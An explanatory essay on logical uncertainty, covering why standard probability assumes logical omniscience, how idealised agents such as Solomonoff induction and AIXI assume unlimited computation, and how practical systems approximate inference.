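# Logical uncertainty in AI system design: how it is set aside, what that costs, and the case for a formal theory

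## What is logical uncertainty, and why does probability theory leave it out?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Someone who has read and understood every line of a computer program may still not know what number it will print. She has all the information she needs to work it out but has not done the computation. The subject lies between probability theory, logic and computer science. It matters to the design of AI systems because a system that writes software or compares complicated plans must act on guesses about computations it has not finished. Standard probability theory, the usual tool for reasoning with incomplete knowledge, does not allow for guesses of this kind.

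Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, introduced the subject in a 2015 paper with the example of a box. A ball enters through the box's input chute, travels through a Rube Goldberg machine (an elaborate chain of levers and ramps), and drops out of one of two output chutes. One observer does not know which machine is inside. Her uncertainty is empirical, meaning that it concerns how the world is, and only observation can remove it. A second observer has the full blueprint and understands every lever, but has not had time to trace the ball's path. His uncertainty is logical, and he could remove it just by thinking longer. MIRI wrote in *New report* (2015), which announced the paper, that most practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty and that no satisfactory theory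 of it yet existed.

A poker player can face both kinds of uncertainty. She has empirical uncertainty because she does not know which cards her opponent holds. She may also have logical uncertainty because, although she knows the rules, she has not worked out which hands those cards could make. Seeing her opponent's cards would remove the empirical uncertainty, but the logical uncertainty would remain until she worked out the combinations. Any bounded reasoner, meaning one with limited time and memory for computation, is in this position most of the time.

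### The inequality that causes the trouble

One law of probability states that if a claim A implies a claim B, then P(A) ≤ P(B), where P(A) is the probability a reasoner gives to A. B holds in every situation where A holds, so B must be at least as likely. People readily break this law. *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?* (Parikh, 2007) recounts a well-known experiment in which participants read a description of Linda, a bright and politically active philosophy graduate. 89% of them rated "Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". The first claim implies the second, so those participants were wrong, and most of them would presumably agree once someone pointed it out.

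With mathematical claims the same law has a much stranger effect, which Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, showed with a digit of pi. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is a 7. In logic, A implies B whenever A cannot be true while B is false. Suppose that the digit is in fact a 7. Then φ could not have been false under any circumstances, so every claim whatever implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. The law now gives

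P(1 + 1 = 2) ≤ P(φ),

and the reasoner must be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument applies to the denial of φ, and P(φ) must be 0. The theory therefore permits certainty one way or certainty the other way, whichever happens to be correct. It forbids the 10% that nearly anyone would give.

Suppose a reasoner ignores the ban and gives 50% to each parity of some very distant digit of pi, keeping the rest of the theory as it is. One of the two parities is impossible, and an impossible claim implies everything. In a race with three runners, it implies that the first wins, that the second wins, and that the third wins, so by the inequality each runner has a probability of at least 50%. Three outcomes that exclude one another now have probabilities adding up to at least 150%. A reasoner therefore can't add a modest guess about arithmetic to an otherwise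 standard set of probabilities without making the rest inconsistent.

An obvious fix is to enforce the inequality only after the reasoner has proved the implication. This stops the problem from spreading, but as Garrabrant and colleagues pointed out, it leaves open the original question of what the probabilities should be before the proof.

The digit-guesser lacks coherence. A set of probabilities is coherent if it agrees with the laws of probability and with all logical relations between the claims. A reasoner can easily check its arithmetic, but those logical relations include ones that nobody has discovered. Full coherence therefore assumes logical omniscience, which means that the reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

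### Why Bayes' rule does not help

One might hope that the trouble stays within pure mathematics, and that a reasoner who learns about the world by observation can ignore it. Bayes' rule is the standard recipe for such learning. For a hypothesis H and evidence E it runs

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E),

where P(H | E) is the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence and P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. To fill in that last term, the reasoner has to know what the hypothesis implies about the evidence.

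In the box example, an observer has two blueprints, thinks each equally likely to describe the machine inside, and sees the ball come out on the left. If the first blueprint sends the ball left and the second sends it right, she should now be certain of the first. If both send it left, she should stay at 50%. If the first sends it right and the second left, she should be certain of the second. Her observation is the same in all three cases, so the right update depends on where each blueprint sends the ball. Until she works that out, she can't use Bayes' rule to calculate her new probabilities.

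In 1980 the philosopher of science Clark Glymour pointed out that Einstein had argued for his gravitational field equations in 1915 from an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had established more than half a century earlier. Because the anomaly (E) was already certain, P(E) = 1. P(E | H) is then also 1, where H is Einstein's theory, and Bayes' rule gives P(H | E) = P(H). This means the anomaly gives the theory no support, but neither Einstein nor anyone else took it that way. In 1983 Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, traced this "problem of old evidence" to logical omniscience. On Garber's account, Einstein became more confident because he discovered that his equations entailed the anomaly. A logically omniscient physicist could never make such a discovery, since he would see everything a theory entails as soon as he thought of it.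 Philosophers had mostly accepted omniscience as a harmless idealisation in a theory of empirical learning. Garber argued that such a theory is incomplete without an account of how people learn logical truths.

Mathematicians face the same problem. The twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. Garrabrant and colleagues reported that when Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, they felt tempted to raise their confidence in the conjecture and asked by how much. A coherent reasoner could not raise its confidence this way, because it already gives the conjecture a probability of 1 or 0.

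### The bets behind the requirement

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed the best-known defence of the laws of probability in the 1920s and 1930s. It treats probabilities as prices. A reasoner who gives a claim a 30% probability should be willing to buy or sell, for 30 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true. Anyone whose probabilities break the laws is open to a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that are each acceptable at the reasoner's own probabilities but together lose money whatever happens.

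In an example from Parikh, Carol assigns 0.3 to an event X, 0.3 to an event Y, and 0.8 to "X or Y". An opponent stakes $3 on X, $3 on Y and $2 against "X or Y", all at Carol's odds. If X or Y happens, the opponent wins at least $7 and loses at most $5. If neither happens, he wins $8 and loses $6. Carol therefore loses at least $2 in every case. Parikh added that such probabilities are unwise but perfectly possible to hold, and that a theory of belief ought to be able to describe them.

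Carol could have found her mistake by adding up her own numbers. Another reasoner must price ten tickets on a remote digit of pi, one for each value from 0 to 9, each paying a dollar if its value is correct. The reasoner has no idea which value is right, so it charges 10 cents for each ticket. These prices add up to one dollar, as they should when exactly one ticket will pay, but a bookie who has computed the digit can still buy the winning ticket for 10 cents and make a 90-cent profit.

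The bookie's single purchase is a Dutch book by the official definition, which requires that the reasoner lose whatever happens. The digit could not have been different, so the ticket pays in every possible state of the world. This distinguishes the bookie from someone who has peeked at a coin before betting on it, because the coin could have landed the other way and the same bet would then have lost. Eells observed in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990) that the opponent needs only logical and mathematical skill to construct a Dutch book, and no knowledge of matters of fact beyond what the reasoner has. To be immune to every such opponent, the reasoner must therefore know every logical fact that any opponent might know, which is logical omniscience again.

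The reasoner with the 10-cent tickets does well by another standard, calibration, which requires that claims given a probability of 70% turn out true about 70% of the time. If the reasoner prices the ticket "this digit is a 7" at 10 cents for thousands of distant digits of pi, about a tenth of those tickets should pay, since the digits show no pattern favouring one value. Garrabrant and colleagues listed calibration among the marks of good reasoning and traced the demand for it to 1967. They also noted that confidence in a 9, without any reason for it, would be suspicious. Yet the 10% is incoherent, while certainty in a 9 would be coherent if the digit happened to be a 9, so a reasoner who cannot compute the digit can be coherent only by luck but can still aim for calibration.

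### What logical uncertainty is not

Newcomers sometimes confuse logical uncertainty with fuzzy logic, which also assigns sentences numbers between 0 and 1. In fuzzy logic, the number usually measures how true a vague claim is, such as "this man is tall". In logical uncertainty, it measures how confident the reasoner is in a claim that is either wholly true or wholly false, such as that a given digit of pi is 7.

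Logical uncertainty does not require randomness. The 87,653rd digit of pi is the same every time it is computed, whereas a fair coin can land differently on each toss. Pi's digits look random to someone who can't calculate them, so 10% is a sensible probability for each possible value, but it reflects only that person's ignorance.

Logical uncertainty is different from undecidability, though the two are easy to confuse. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable, provided a mechanical procedure can list the axioms. A reasoner can be uncertain about those statements, but most of the claims at issue here are decidable and would just take too much computation to decide. For example, suppose a program checks whether any string of fewer than a googol symbols (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred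 zeros) is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about the primes. The search is finite, so the program must eventually print "found" or "not found". But no physical computer could finish the search, and a person who has read every line of the program still does not know which message it would print.

Parikh objected to explaining such ignorance by computational complexity, the theory of how the resources needed to solve problems grow with their size. That theory classifies infinite families of questions, but any single question can be answered quickly by some method. If Goldbach's conjecture about sums of primes is true, for example, some sound set of axioms includes it as an axiom and so proves it in one line. The objection seems right, and it means that how much computation a question takes depends on the reasoner and its methods. The bookie with a stored table of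 digits can look up an answer that a reasoner without the table would have to compute.

### Attempts to weaken the theory

Jacob Bernoulli and George Boole worked on the connection between logic and probability long before anyone objected that probability theory demands too much of limited reasoners. Garrabrant and colleagues traced this objection back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, who recognised in 1950 that coherent probabilities require logical omniscience and proposed a weaker condition for reasoners without it. In 1967 Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory of subjective probability, restated the objection in terms of cost. Someone who must bet money on a remote digit of pi can comply fully with the theory only by computing the digit, even when the computation costs more than the prize.

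*Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012, first published in 1967) starts from Savage's example. The usual axioms require probability 1 for any claim whose denial is logically impossible. Ian Hacking replaced logical possibility with personal possibility, where a sentence is possible for a person if she does not know it to be false. He also did not assume that people know everything that follows from what they know. A person can know p, know that p implies q, and know the rule that leads from the two to q, yet not know q because she has never put them together. Eells thought this went too far. Hacking defended his axioms with a betting argument in which the bookie knows no more logic than the reasoner and so cannot exploit a mistake she has not noticed. By this very low standard, a person counts as rational as long as she is unaware of being incoherent.

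Garber tried a different route in 1983: he kept coherence and changed the list of possible worlds. A scientist with a particular problem, he argued, works with a short list of sentences and not with an ideal language that can express everything. Let the list include "H entails E" as a single unanalysed sentence, true in some of the states under consideration and false in others. The scientist can then give it any probability, and no bet will lose in every state on the list. Garber added a requirement to make the new sentence behave like an implication. Writing H ⊢ E for "H entails E", it is

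P(H & E & (H ⊢ E)) = P(H & (H ⊢ E)),

so that anyone certain of H and of H ⊢ E is also certain of E. He proved that probabilities exist which satisfy this rule and still leave every such sentence strictly between 0 and 1, apart from trivial cases. Einstein could then coherently have been unsure whether his equations entailed the anomaly, and have gained confidence in them when he found out.

Garber had shown that the discovery could raise confidence in the theory, but not that it should. Richard Jeffrey gave conditions under which it must. One was that learning that the theory has *some* definite implication about Mercury, right or wrong, should not lower one's confidence in it. Eells found a case where this condition fails. A physicist is 60% confident in a theory and thinks it equally likely to entail the observed orbit or to contradict it. She then learns that it does one or the other.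 There is now a 50% chance that the theory contradicts the observed orbit and is therefore false, so her confidence in it can be at most 50%. She may still gain confidence on learning that the theory entails the observed orbit, so the objection weakens Jeffrey's argument more than his conclusion.

Eells had a more serious objection to Garber's own scheme. Under it, a rational person must still be certain of every tautology that can be built from the sentences on the list, including tautologies thousands of symbols long. Yet she need not be certain that "everything that is F is F" if that sentence is on the list as an unanalysed whole. Eells argued that the logical facts a rational person must see should depend on how hard they are to see, but he left the measure of difficulty to others. Haim Gaifman returned to the problem in 2004 with a proposal for assigning probabilities to arithmetical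 statements under limited resources.

### Whether the theory needs repair at all

Some philosophers would keep the axioms as they are. Declan Smithies, for example, defended logical omniscience in 2015 as a requirement of ideal rationality. On this view, people who do not know the digit of pi fall short of the ideal, but they need not be blamed for it. An ideal may be right even if almost everyone falls short of it. People also fall short on much easier questions. Parikh cited a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but 47 of 93 students at Princeton and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan got its price wrong.

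Garber objected that this ideal counts ignorance of the smallest prime above one million as a failure of rationality, but not ignorance of the number of volumes in the Library of Congress, although a person could have good reasons for never having looked up either. The ideal also gives no guidance to someone who has not computed a digit and must decide how likely each value is. A person who assigns 10% to each value and a person who assigns 95% to a 4 for no reason both fall short of it. The ideal reasoner could tell which of them is closer to the truth, but only by knowing the digit.

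In *Logical omniscience*, a 2026 post, Schwarz doubts that either side has found the central problem. He argues that some apparent ignorance of necessary truths is really ignorance about words. A man outside in a T-shirt may say he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit, when he knows how warm it is but doesn't know the Fahrenheit scale. The hard cases are different, as when a poor chess player makes a move that allows checkmate in two. He knew that the bishop could go to that square, and he knew each of his possible replies and what could follow them, so he would learn no new facts from an explanation of the blunder. He had all the information but failed to put it into the form he needed to choose a move.

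On this view, assigning probabilities to "impossible worlds", where the bad move is safe, describes the mistake without explaining its cause. Schwarz asked what such a world would be like, and whether the bishop would be unable to move there or its move would pose no threat. He had more sympathy for theories that divide a mind into separate fragments of information, but found them too crude as well, since the same player can combine two or three facts and fail to combine seven or eight. He wrote that we need a model of how agents store information and retrieve it in the format that a decision calls for.

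This may well be the better account of why the player blundered, but it does not yet show how confident he should be in a move while his clock is running. Someone who must price a bet on a digit of pi also needs to know how confident to be, whatever the cause of her ignorance. Schwarz was unsure that a general model of storage and retrieval is possible. Retrieval can fail because the conversion between formats is too hard, because the mind has indexed its contents badly, or for many other reasons, and these may have no simple description at the level of theories of rational belief.

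## Why do the ideal designs for general AI assume unlimited reasoning?

The best-known mathematical models of an ideal AI system describe an agent that may know very little about its surroundings but has already worked out everything its knowledge implies. Such an agent could not overlook checkmate in two, as a chess player might. Each model leaves some empirical question open but assumes that some enormous computation is already done. The models' designers knew that no machine could do the computation, and they had reasons for assuming it anyway.

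### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a general method for predicting how a sequence of data will continue. The method assumes that some computer program produces the data, and it is uncertain only about which program. Each program starts with a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1024 and a 20-bit program has about one in a million. The probability of data beginning with a string x is the total weight of all the programs whose output begins with x. As Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, wrote it,

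ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), with the sum running over every program p whose output begins with x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. To find the probability that a particular symbol comes next, the method divides the weight of the programs that print x followed by that symbol by the weight of all those that print x.

Suppose the data are the binary digits of pi. A short program prints them, and after the first few digits it holds most of the remaining weight. From then on, as Hutter noted, the method predicts each new digit with high probability. It can do this because it has the pi program's output, no matter how far along the sequence the digit is. A person who knows the sequence is pi but can't compute the next digit would have to give 0 and 1 a probability of 50% each.

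Hutter also gave a limit on the method's errors. If the shortest program for a sequence is K bits long, the method's squared prediction errors add up to at most about 0.35 × K, however many predictions it makes. For a 1,000-bit program, that is about 350. The limit depends on the program's length but not on how long the program runs.

No computer can calculate ξ exactly, because some programs run forever without printing anything more and no general procedure can identify them all. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) treats the method as an idealisation of learning with unbounded computation, then strengthens it with an oracle, a device that supplies answers the computer could not work out. It proves that a rival predictor can beat this version only to the extent that the rival already contains information about the data, a bound that again measures information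 but not computing time.

### AIXI

Hutter turned Solomonoff's predictor into an agent called AIXI in 2000. In each cycle AIXI takes an action a and receives an observation o and a reward r. Its aim is to collect as much reward as possible up to some final cycle m. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give its rule for choosing the action in cycle k as

a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{e_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_k + … + r_m) × W,

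where e_k stands for the observation and reward of cycle k taken together. The formula is easiest to read from the right. W is the total weight of all the programs that could be the agent's environment and would respond to the actions a_1 to a_m with exactly these observations and rewards. Each program has the same weight as in Solomonoff's method, halving with every extra bit. The brackets hold the reward that the agent would collect from now on. The alternating sums and maxima then average over what the agent might see in each later cycle and pick the best action for each case. The rule returns the first action of the best plan.

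AIXI's design assumes unlimited computing power, which it uses to run every possible environment on every possible sequence of actions and to examine every possible future. With ten actions and ten possible responses per cycle, a plan that covers 20 cycles has 10^40 futures to examine. AIXI can therefore be very unsure which environment it is in, although it always knows what a given environment would do.

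Hutter gave the example of a message encoded with the RSA cipher. Anyone may know the public key, which is the product of two large primes, but reading the message requires the primes themselves. The key determines the primes, so an eavesdropper who has the key and the coded message lacks only computation, and the cipher's security depends on her logical uncertainty. Hutter observed that decoding is easy for AIXI, because a program that factors the key and decodes the message is short, and AIXI penalises programs for their length but not their running time. He considered this separation of learning from computing time one of the main insights behind the theory.

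Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that AIXI is not even limit computable. A quantity is limit computable if some program can output a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, even if there is no way to tell when it has. One obstacle is that when two actions are equally good, a program that keeps refining its estimates of both may never establish that they are equal, even though the agent could take either. Leike and Hutter found a limit-computable version by accepting any action within a small margin of the best and changing how AIXI defines value over an infinite future. They argued that an ideal that is not limit computable could not guide practical research.

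AIXI remains a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a measure of machine intelligence on which AIXI by definition has the highest possible score, and says the main difficulty is that neither AIXI nor the measure is computable.

### Replacing free computation with proof

Hutter's answer to the problem of cost was a second agent, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to a length l that respond within t steps per cycle. Each candidate program outputs an action together with a rating, which is its estimate of the reward to come. A program could win by printing a huge rating, so AIXItl admits only those for which it finds a proof that the rating never exceeds the reward that AIXI's own formula would predict. The algorithm works as follows:

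1. Write out every string of a fixed length l_P, check whether it is a valid proof that some program never overrates itself, and keep the programs that pass.
2. Discard any program longer than l.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program for up to t steps on the history so far, and set the rating to zero if no answer appears in time.
4. Take the action that comes with the highest rating, observe the result, and go back to step 3.

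Judged by these ratings, Hutter proved, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. Each cycle takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. If l is 1,000 bits, about the length of a short sentence in plain text, 2^l is roughly 10^301. The setup takes on the order of l_P² × 2^(l_P) steps, which is normally far more, because the proof about a program is usually much longer than the program. Hutter thought AIXItl could be implemented directly only for toy problems at best.

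AIXItl is finite, but it still cannot represent uncertainty about a computation. It accepts a program's rating in full if the rating comes with a proof and otherwise ignores it, however often the program has chosen well. Hutter acknowledged that some programs might produce good actions quickly but take unreasonably long to justify them. He also wrote that human thinking has an advantage in not requiring rigorous proof of every estimate, though he thought this saved time rather than improved the quality of decisions.

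### Bayesian networks

AI engineers have made far more use of Bayesian networks, which Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s. A network consists of a set of variables, arrows from each variable to those it directly influences, and the probability of each value of a variable given the values of the variables that point to it. Together, these probabilities determine the probability of every combination of values, and therefore the answer to every question about the variables.

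Suppose a lamp goes dark if its fuse has blown, which has a probability of 10%, or if its bulb has failed, which has an independent probability of 20%. A radio on the same fuse is always silent if the fuse has blown, and is silent 5% of the time otherwise. The lamp is dark and the radio is silent. How likely is it that the bulb has failed?

Three combinations fit: both parts have failed (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02), only the fuse has blown (0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08), or only the bulb has failed and the radio is silent for some other reason (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.009). The bulb has failed in the first and third, which make up 0.029 of the total 0.109, so the probability that it has failed is about 27%. Someone who knew all the numbers in the network but had not done this calculation would be empirically uncertain about the bulb and logically uncertain about the 27%. The network represents only her uncertainty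 about the bulb. It has no variable for the claim "the answer is above 25%", and standard probability theory requires that claim to have a probability of 1 because it follows from the numbers.

The sum here has three terms, but a network with 60 unobserved two-valued variables has more than 10^18 combinations. Some methods avoid most of this work when the arrows form a tree or nearly do. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that is fast for every network. Such a method would also give a fast way to solve thousands of other problems, and no one has found one for those in decades of trying.

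The proof encodes a logic puzzle as a network. Each variable in the puzzle becomes a fair coin flip, each condition gets a variable that is true when the coins satisfy it, and a final variable is true when every condition is satisfied. The probability that the final variable is true is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so computing that probability shows whether a solution exists.

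In 1993, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed that it is also NP-hard to estimate a conditional probability to within any fixed margin smaller than 0.5. An estimate of 50% is always within 0.5 of the truth, so in the worst case it is hard to guarantee even slightly better accuracy than that. To see why, suppose a fast method could estimate the probability that the first coin in the same puzzle is heads, given that all the conditions hold, with an error always below 0.5. An estimate above 50% would mean that some solution has heads for that coin, and an estimate below 50% would mean that some solution has tails. One could fix that coin accordingly and repeat the process for each remaining coin to find a whole solution. Both results concern worst cases, and working systems often get useful estimates by sampling.

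### Planning and games

Under expected utility theory, an agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adds up the results, and chooses the action with the highest total. This assumes that the agent can work out the outcomes and finish the sums. Leike and Hutter collected results on how hard this is even when the agent has a complete description of its environment. If the agent can always see the exact state of the environment, the work grows at a manageable rate with the number of states. If it sees only part of the state, deciding whether any plan over a fixed number of steps reaches a given value belongs to a class of problems that most computer scientists believe are even harder than the logic puzzles above. Without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can solve this problem in general.

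Game theory usually makes the same assumption for several agents at once. The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both players can force a draw. Perfectly rational players would know which before the first move and would have little reason to play.

### Why theorists accept the assumption

Chess also provides the best argument for this idealisation. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the next move does not follow necessarily from the position on the board, as each step of a calculation follows from the last. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly by searching the full tree of moves and replies. No computer can search that tree, but the description let programmers understand what their shortcuts were approximating. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human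 Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that researchers need a similar description of general intelligence before they can justify confidence in a practical design.

Hutter similarly argued that unlimited computing power would make chess trivial but would not by itself produce a machine that can drive a car, because nobody had precisely specified that problem. AIXI was his attempt at such a specification, and he claimed to have reduced AI to "(mere) computational questions". Researchers can then look for substitutes that need less computation. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) suggests viewing practical algorithms as versions of AIXItl that replace exhaustive search with selective search, and *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) had already combined a restricted class of models with approximate planning.

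This is a good reason to study an unlimited reasoner first. However, a chess programmer can learn from the full tree only what each position is really worth, not how much to trust an estimate after searching a millionth of the tree. Programmers had to find that out by other means. Likewise, AIXI's formula can be used to check whether an estimate was right, but it doesn't include a method for forming one. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that reasoning under logical uncertainty needs an ideal of its own.

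### Agents inside the world they model

The assumption causes a different problem for an agent that is part of its environment. Demski and Garrabrant compared AIXI to Alexei, a man playing a video game who can hold the whole game in his head. He may not know which game he is playing, but he knows what every sequence of button presses would do in each possible game. Emmy, by contrast, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store a complete model of it, let alone run one, and she has to guess at what her beliefs imply.

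Researchers have recently tried to put AIXI in Emmy's position. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied the most direct change, in which the agent uses Solomonoff's method to predict its own actions along with its observations. They proved that this version can fail to learn an extremely simple environment that returns the agent's last action as its reward. The failure occurs when an adversary chooses the actions, and they did not know whether the agent's own choices would ever produce it. A standard adjustment that makes the probabilities add up to 1 removes the failure in all deterministic environments.

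Wyeth and Hutter preferred an approach based on reflective oracles, which MIRI researchers introduced in 2015. A reflective oracle answers questions about the probable output of programs that may consult the oracle, and it avoids contradiction by answering some questions at random. An agent with such an oracle can treat other agents like itself as ordinary parts of the environment. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, so this agent, unlike AIXI, has a procedure that approaches its behaviour over time. They still called it a "computationally unbounded model of intelligence" and regarded this as its one serious limitation.

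*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same oracle. Its agent starts with a prior over universes that contain the agent, and predicts its own actions and everyone else's together. Two such agents could face an endless regress, each predicting what the other predicts about it. The oracle supplies a consistent set of predictions at once, so neither agent has to work through the regress.

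Meulemans and colleagues wrote that any further explicit reasoning would be redundant for this ideal agent. They contrasted it with a neural network that predicts imperfectly and may do better if it first writes out several rounds of "she thinks that I think". Those rounds add computation but no new observations, so the network's uncertainty is partly logical. The ideal agent is now part of its world, but its design still assumes unlimited reasoning.

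### Designs that begin with limited resources

A few researchers started from the opposite assumption. Since the 1990s, Pei Wang has developed the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) for systems that never have enough knowledge or time. NARS replaces the single probability with two numbers, frequency and confidence. The frequency is the share of the evidence considered so far that supports a statement. The confidence is w/(w + k), where w is the amount of evidence and k is a constant, usually 1. Three favourable cases out of four give a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.8, while 300 out of 400 give the same frequency and a confidence of about 0.998. Both numbers depend only on the evidence the system has had time to use, so it can state a belief at any moment and revise it later.

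In exchange, NARS gives up coherence. Two lines of reasoning can give different values for the same statement, and the system may not detect the conflict until both happen to come up together. Unlike Solomonoff induction, NARS has no guarantee that its beliefs will approach the truth at a known rate.

In *Probabilistic Logic Networks*, Goertzel, Iklé and colleagues borrowed from NARS but were unwilling to give up probability. They accepted the physicist Richard Cox's argument that any measure of plausibility with a few common-sense properties must be probability on some scale. Their framework (PLN) therefore aims to agree with probability theory wherever the theory gives an answer with a reasonable amount of computation, and it uses rules of thumb elsewhere. They wanted it to handle inferences with billions of premises.

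PLN's basic rule for chaining two statements shows the drawback of this. In a school of 1,000 pupils, half wear glasses and 600 read every day. Of the pupils with glasses, 90% read every day, which means that 30% of those without glasses do. The chess club has 100 members, 80 of whom wear glasses. To estimate how many members read every day, the rule assumes that those with glasses are typical of all pupils with glasses, and those without are typical of all pupils without. It adds 90% of the 80 to 30% of the 20 and gets 78, but the facts given allow any number from 30 to 100. The rule is quick because it leaves out any other information the system may have about the club, including facts that would settle the question. A long chain of such steps can magnify the error.

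Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian took a third approach in 1995, which they called bounded optimality. They stopped asking which action is best and asked which program is best for a given machine. In symbols, the bounded-optimal program is

l* = arg max V(l, M, E), with l ranging over all the programs that machine M can run,

where V is the average value that program l achieves on M across a class of environments E. The definition counts time properly, because a program that thinks for too long acts too late and scores badly. It keeps expected utility but applies it to the choice of program, and the winning program need not contain any probabilities.

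The definition doesn't say how to find that program, so it still assumes unlimited reasoning, now by the designer instead of the agent. For example, if E contains only a question about the 87,653rd digit of pi, the best program prints the correct digit, and a designer who is logically uncertain about that digit can't tell which program is best. The definition gives a more sensible answer if E covers more digits than the machine can store or compute in time, because the best program must then guess some of them. Russell and Subramanian found exact optimality too strict for most purposes, so they proposed a weaker standard under which a program need only match the best one when given a machine that is faster by some constant factor.

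### How much uncertainty is logical?

Soares and Fallenstein credited Gaifman's 2004 paper with the claim that almost all practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty. One way to test the claim is to imagine giving a reasoner unlimited computing power but no new observations, and ask how much of its uncertainty would remain.

In many tasks, unlimited reasoning would leave no uncertainty. The factors of a public key, the output of a program on a known input and the result of perfect play in chess all follow from what the reasoner already has. A system that writes software spends much of its time on questions like these. In other tasks, much uncertainty would remain. After finishing the calculation for the lamp, a person is still only 27% sure that the bulb has failed, and more thought won't improve on that until she tests the bulb. A doctor waiting for a biopsy result and an investor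 whose shares depend on next month's election are in a similar position. They too have consequences they haven't worked out, so the claim holds for them as Soares and Fallenstein worded it, but one good observation would help them far more than extra computing.

It can be hard to tell whether one's uncertainty is logical or about the world. Suppose a statistician receives a few hundred digits of pi, starting at the millionth place, without being told their source. She finds no pattern, gives each possible next digit a 10% probability, and assumes that a random process is producing them. Solomonoff's method would need only about 20 extra bits to specify the starting point, and it would soon predict the rest of the sequence almost without error. The digits she already has contain nearly all the information she needs, so most of her uncertainty is logical, although she has no way of knowing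 it.

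## How do working AI systems estimate results they cannot compute?

Engineers have to build systems that plan or draw inferences without a theory of logical uncertainty. They use methods that approximate the answer in a reasonable time, and judge them mostly by how well the answers turn out. Few of these methods also estimate how far an answer may be from the exact result.

### Approximate inference

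Exact inference in a Bayesian network can take too long, so most programs estimate the answer by sampling or by fitting a simpler distribution. In the earlier example, where a lamp is dark and a radio on the same fuse is silent, exact inference gives a probability of about 27% that the lamp's bulb has failed.

A sampling program could estimate this by simulating the network 1,000 times. In each run it picks the state of the fuse, the bulb and the radio at random, using the network's probabilities. It discards every run that doesn't end with a dark lamp and a silent radio. About 109 runs remain, and the bulb has failed in about 29 of them. With so few runs, the typical error is about four percentage points. Four times as many runs would halve the error.

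If the evidence is unlikely, the program discards almost every run. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids this by starting from one combination that fits the evidence and making a long series of small random changes. At each step the program proposes a change, such as changing the bulb from working to failed, and compares the probabilities of the old and new combinations. It always accepts a more probable combination, and it accepts one that is a quarter as probable a quarter of the time. Because each step compares only two combinations, the program never has to add up the probabilities of all of them. Over many steps, the share with a failed bulb approaches the exact probability that the bulb has failed, given the evidence.

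This guarantee holds only for an endless run, and only if the program can get from any combination to any other. Suppose the two faults could never occur together. A program that changes one part at a time could then never get from "only the fuse" to "only the bulb". If it started with a blown fuse, it would report a 0% probability that the bulb had failed, and its samples would all agree. In real models, the combinations in between are more often very unlikely than impossible, so the program would eventually get through them, though perhaps not in a reasonable time.

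Variational inference replaces the exact distribution p with the closest distribution q from a simpler family. "Closest" usually means that q has the smallest value of

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)),

where the sum runs over all combinations x. A common choice of family treats the unknowns as independent. For the lamp this works out badly. The evidence rules out the combination in which both parts still work, and the sum is infinite if q gives that combination any probability. An independent q that leaves both parts in doubt always does, so q has to be certain about one of them. The best choice gives the fuse a 100% probability of having blown and the bulb a 20% probability of having failed, while the exact figures are 92% and 27%. The method does guarantee a lower bound on the probability of the evidence, which here is 10% when the true figure is 10.9%. But it gives no limit on the error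 in the 20%.

Users of both methods usually report the output as if it were the exact posterior, the distribution that Bayes' rule would give. One reason is that the model's variables describe fuses and bulbs, not the calculation, so the model cannot represent numerical error. Another is that after a long sampling run this error is often small compared with the uncertainty about the world. Statisticians often have good bounds on numerical errors, but *Probabilistic Integration* (2015) pointed out that they don't routinely include this uncertainty in their analyses. A program that takes the 20% as input therefore treats it as exact.

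### Putting a probability on the error

Researchers in a small field called probabilistic numerics try to fill this gap. *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations* (2015) describes the field's methods as replacing a single estimate with a probability distribution over possible solutions and updating that distribution as the computation proceeds.

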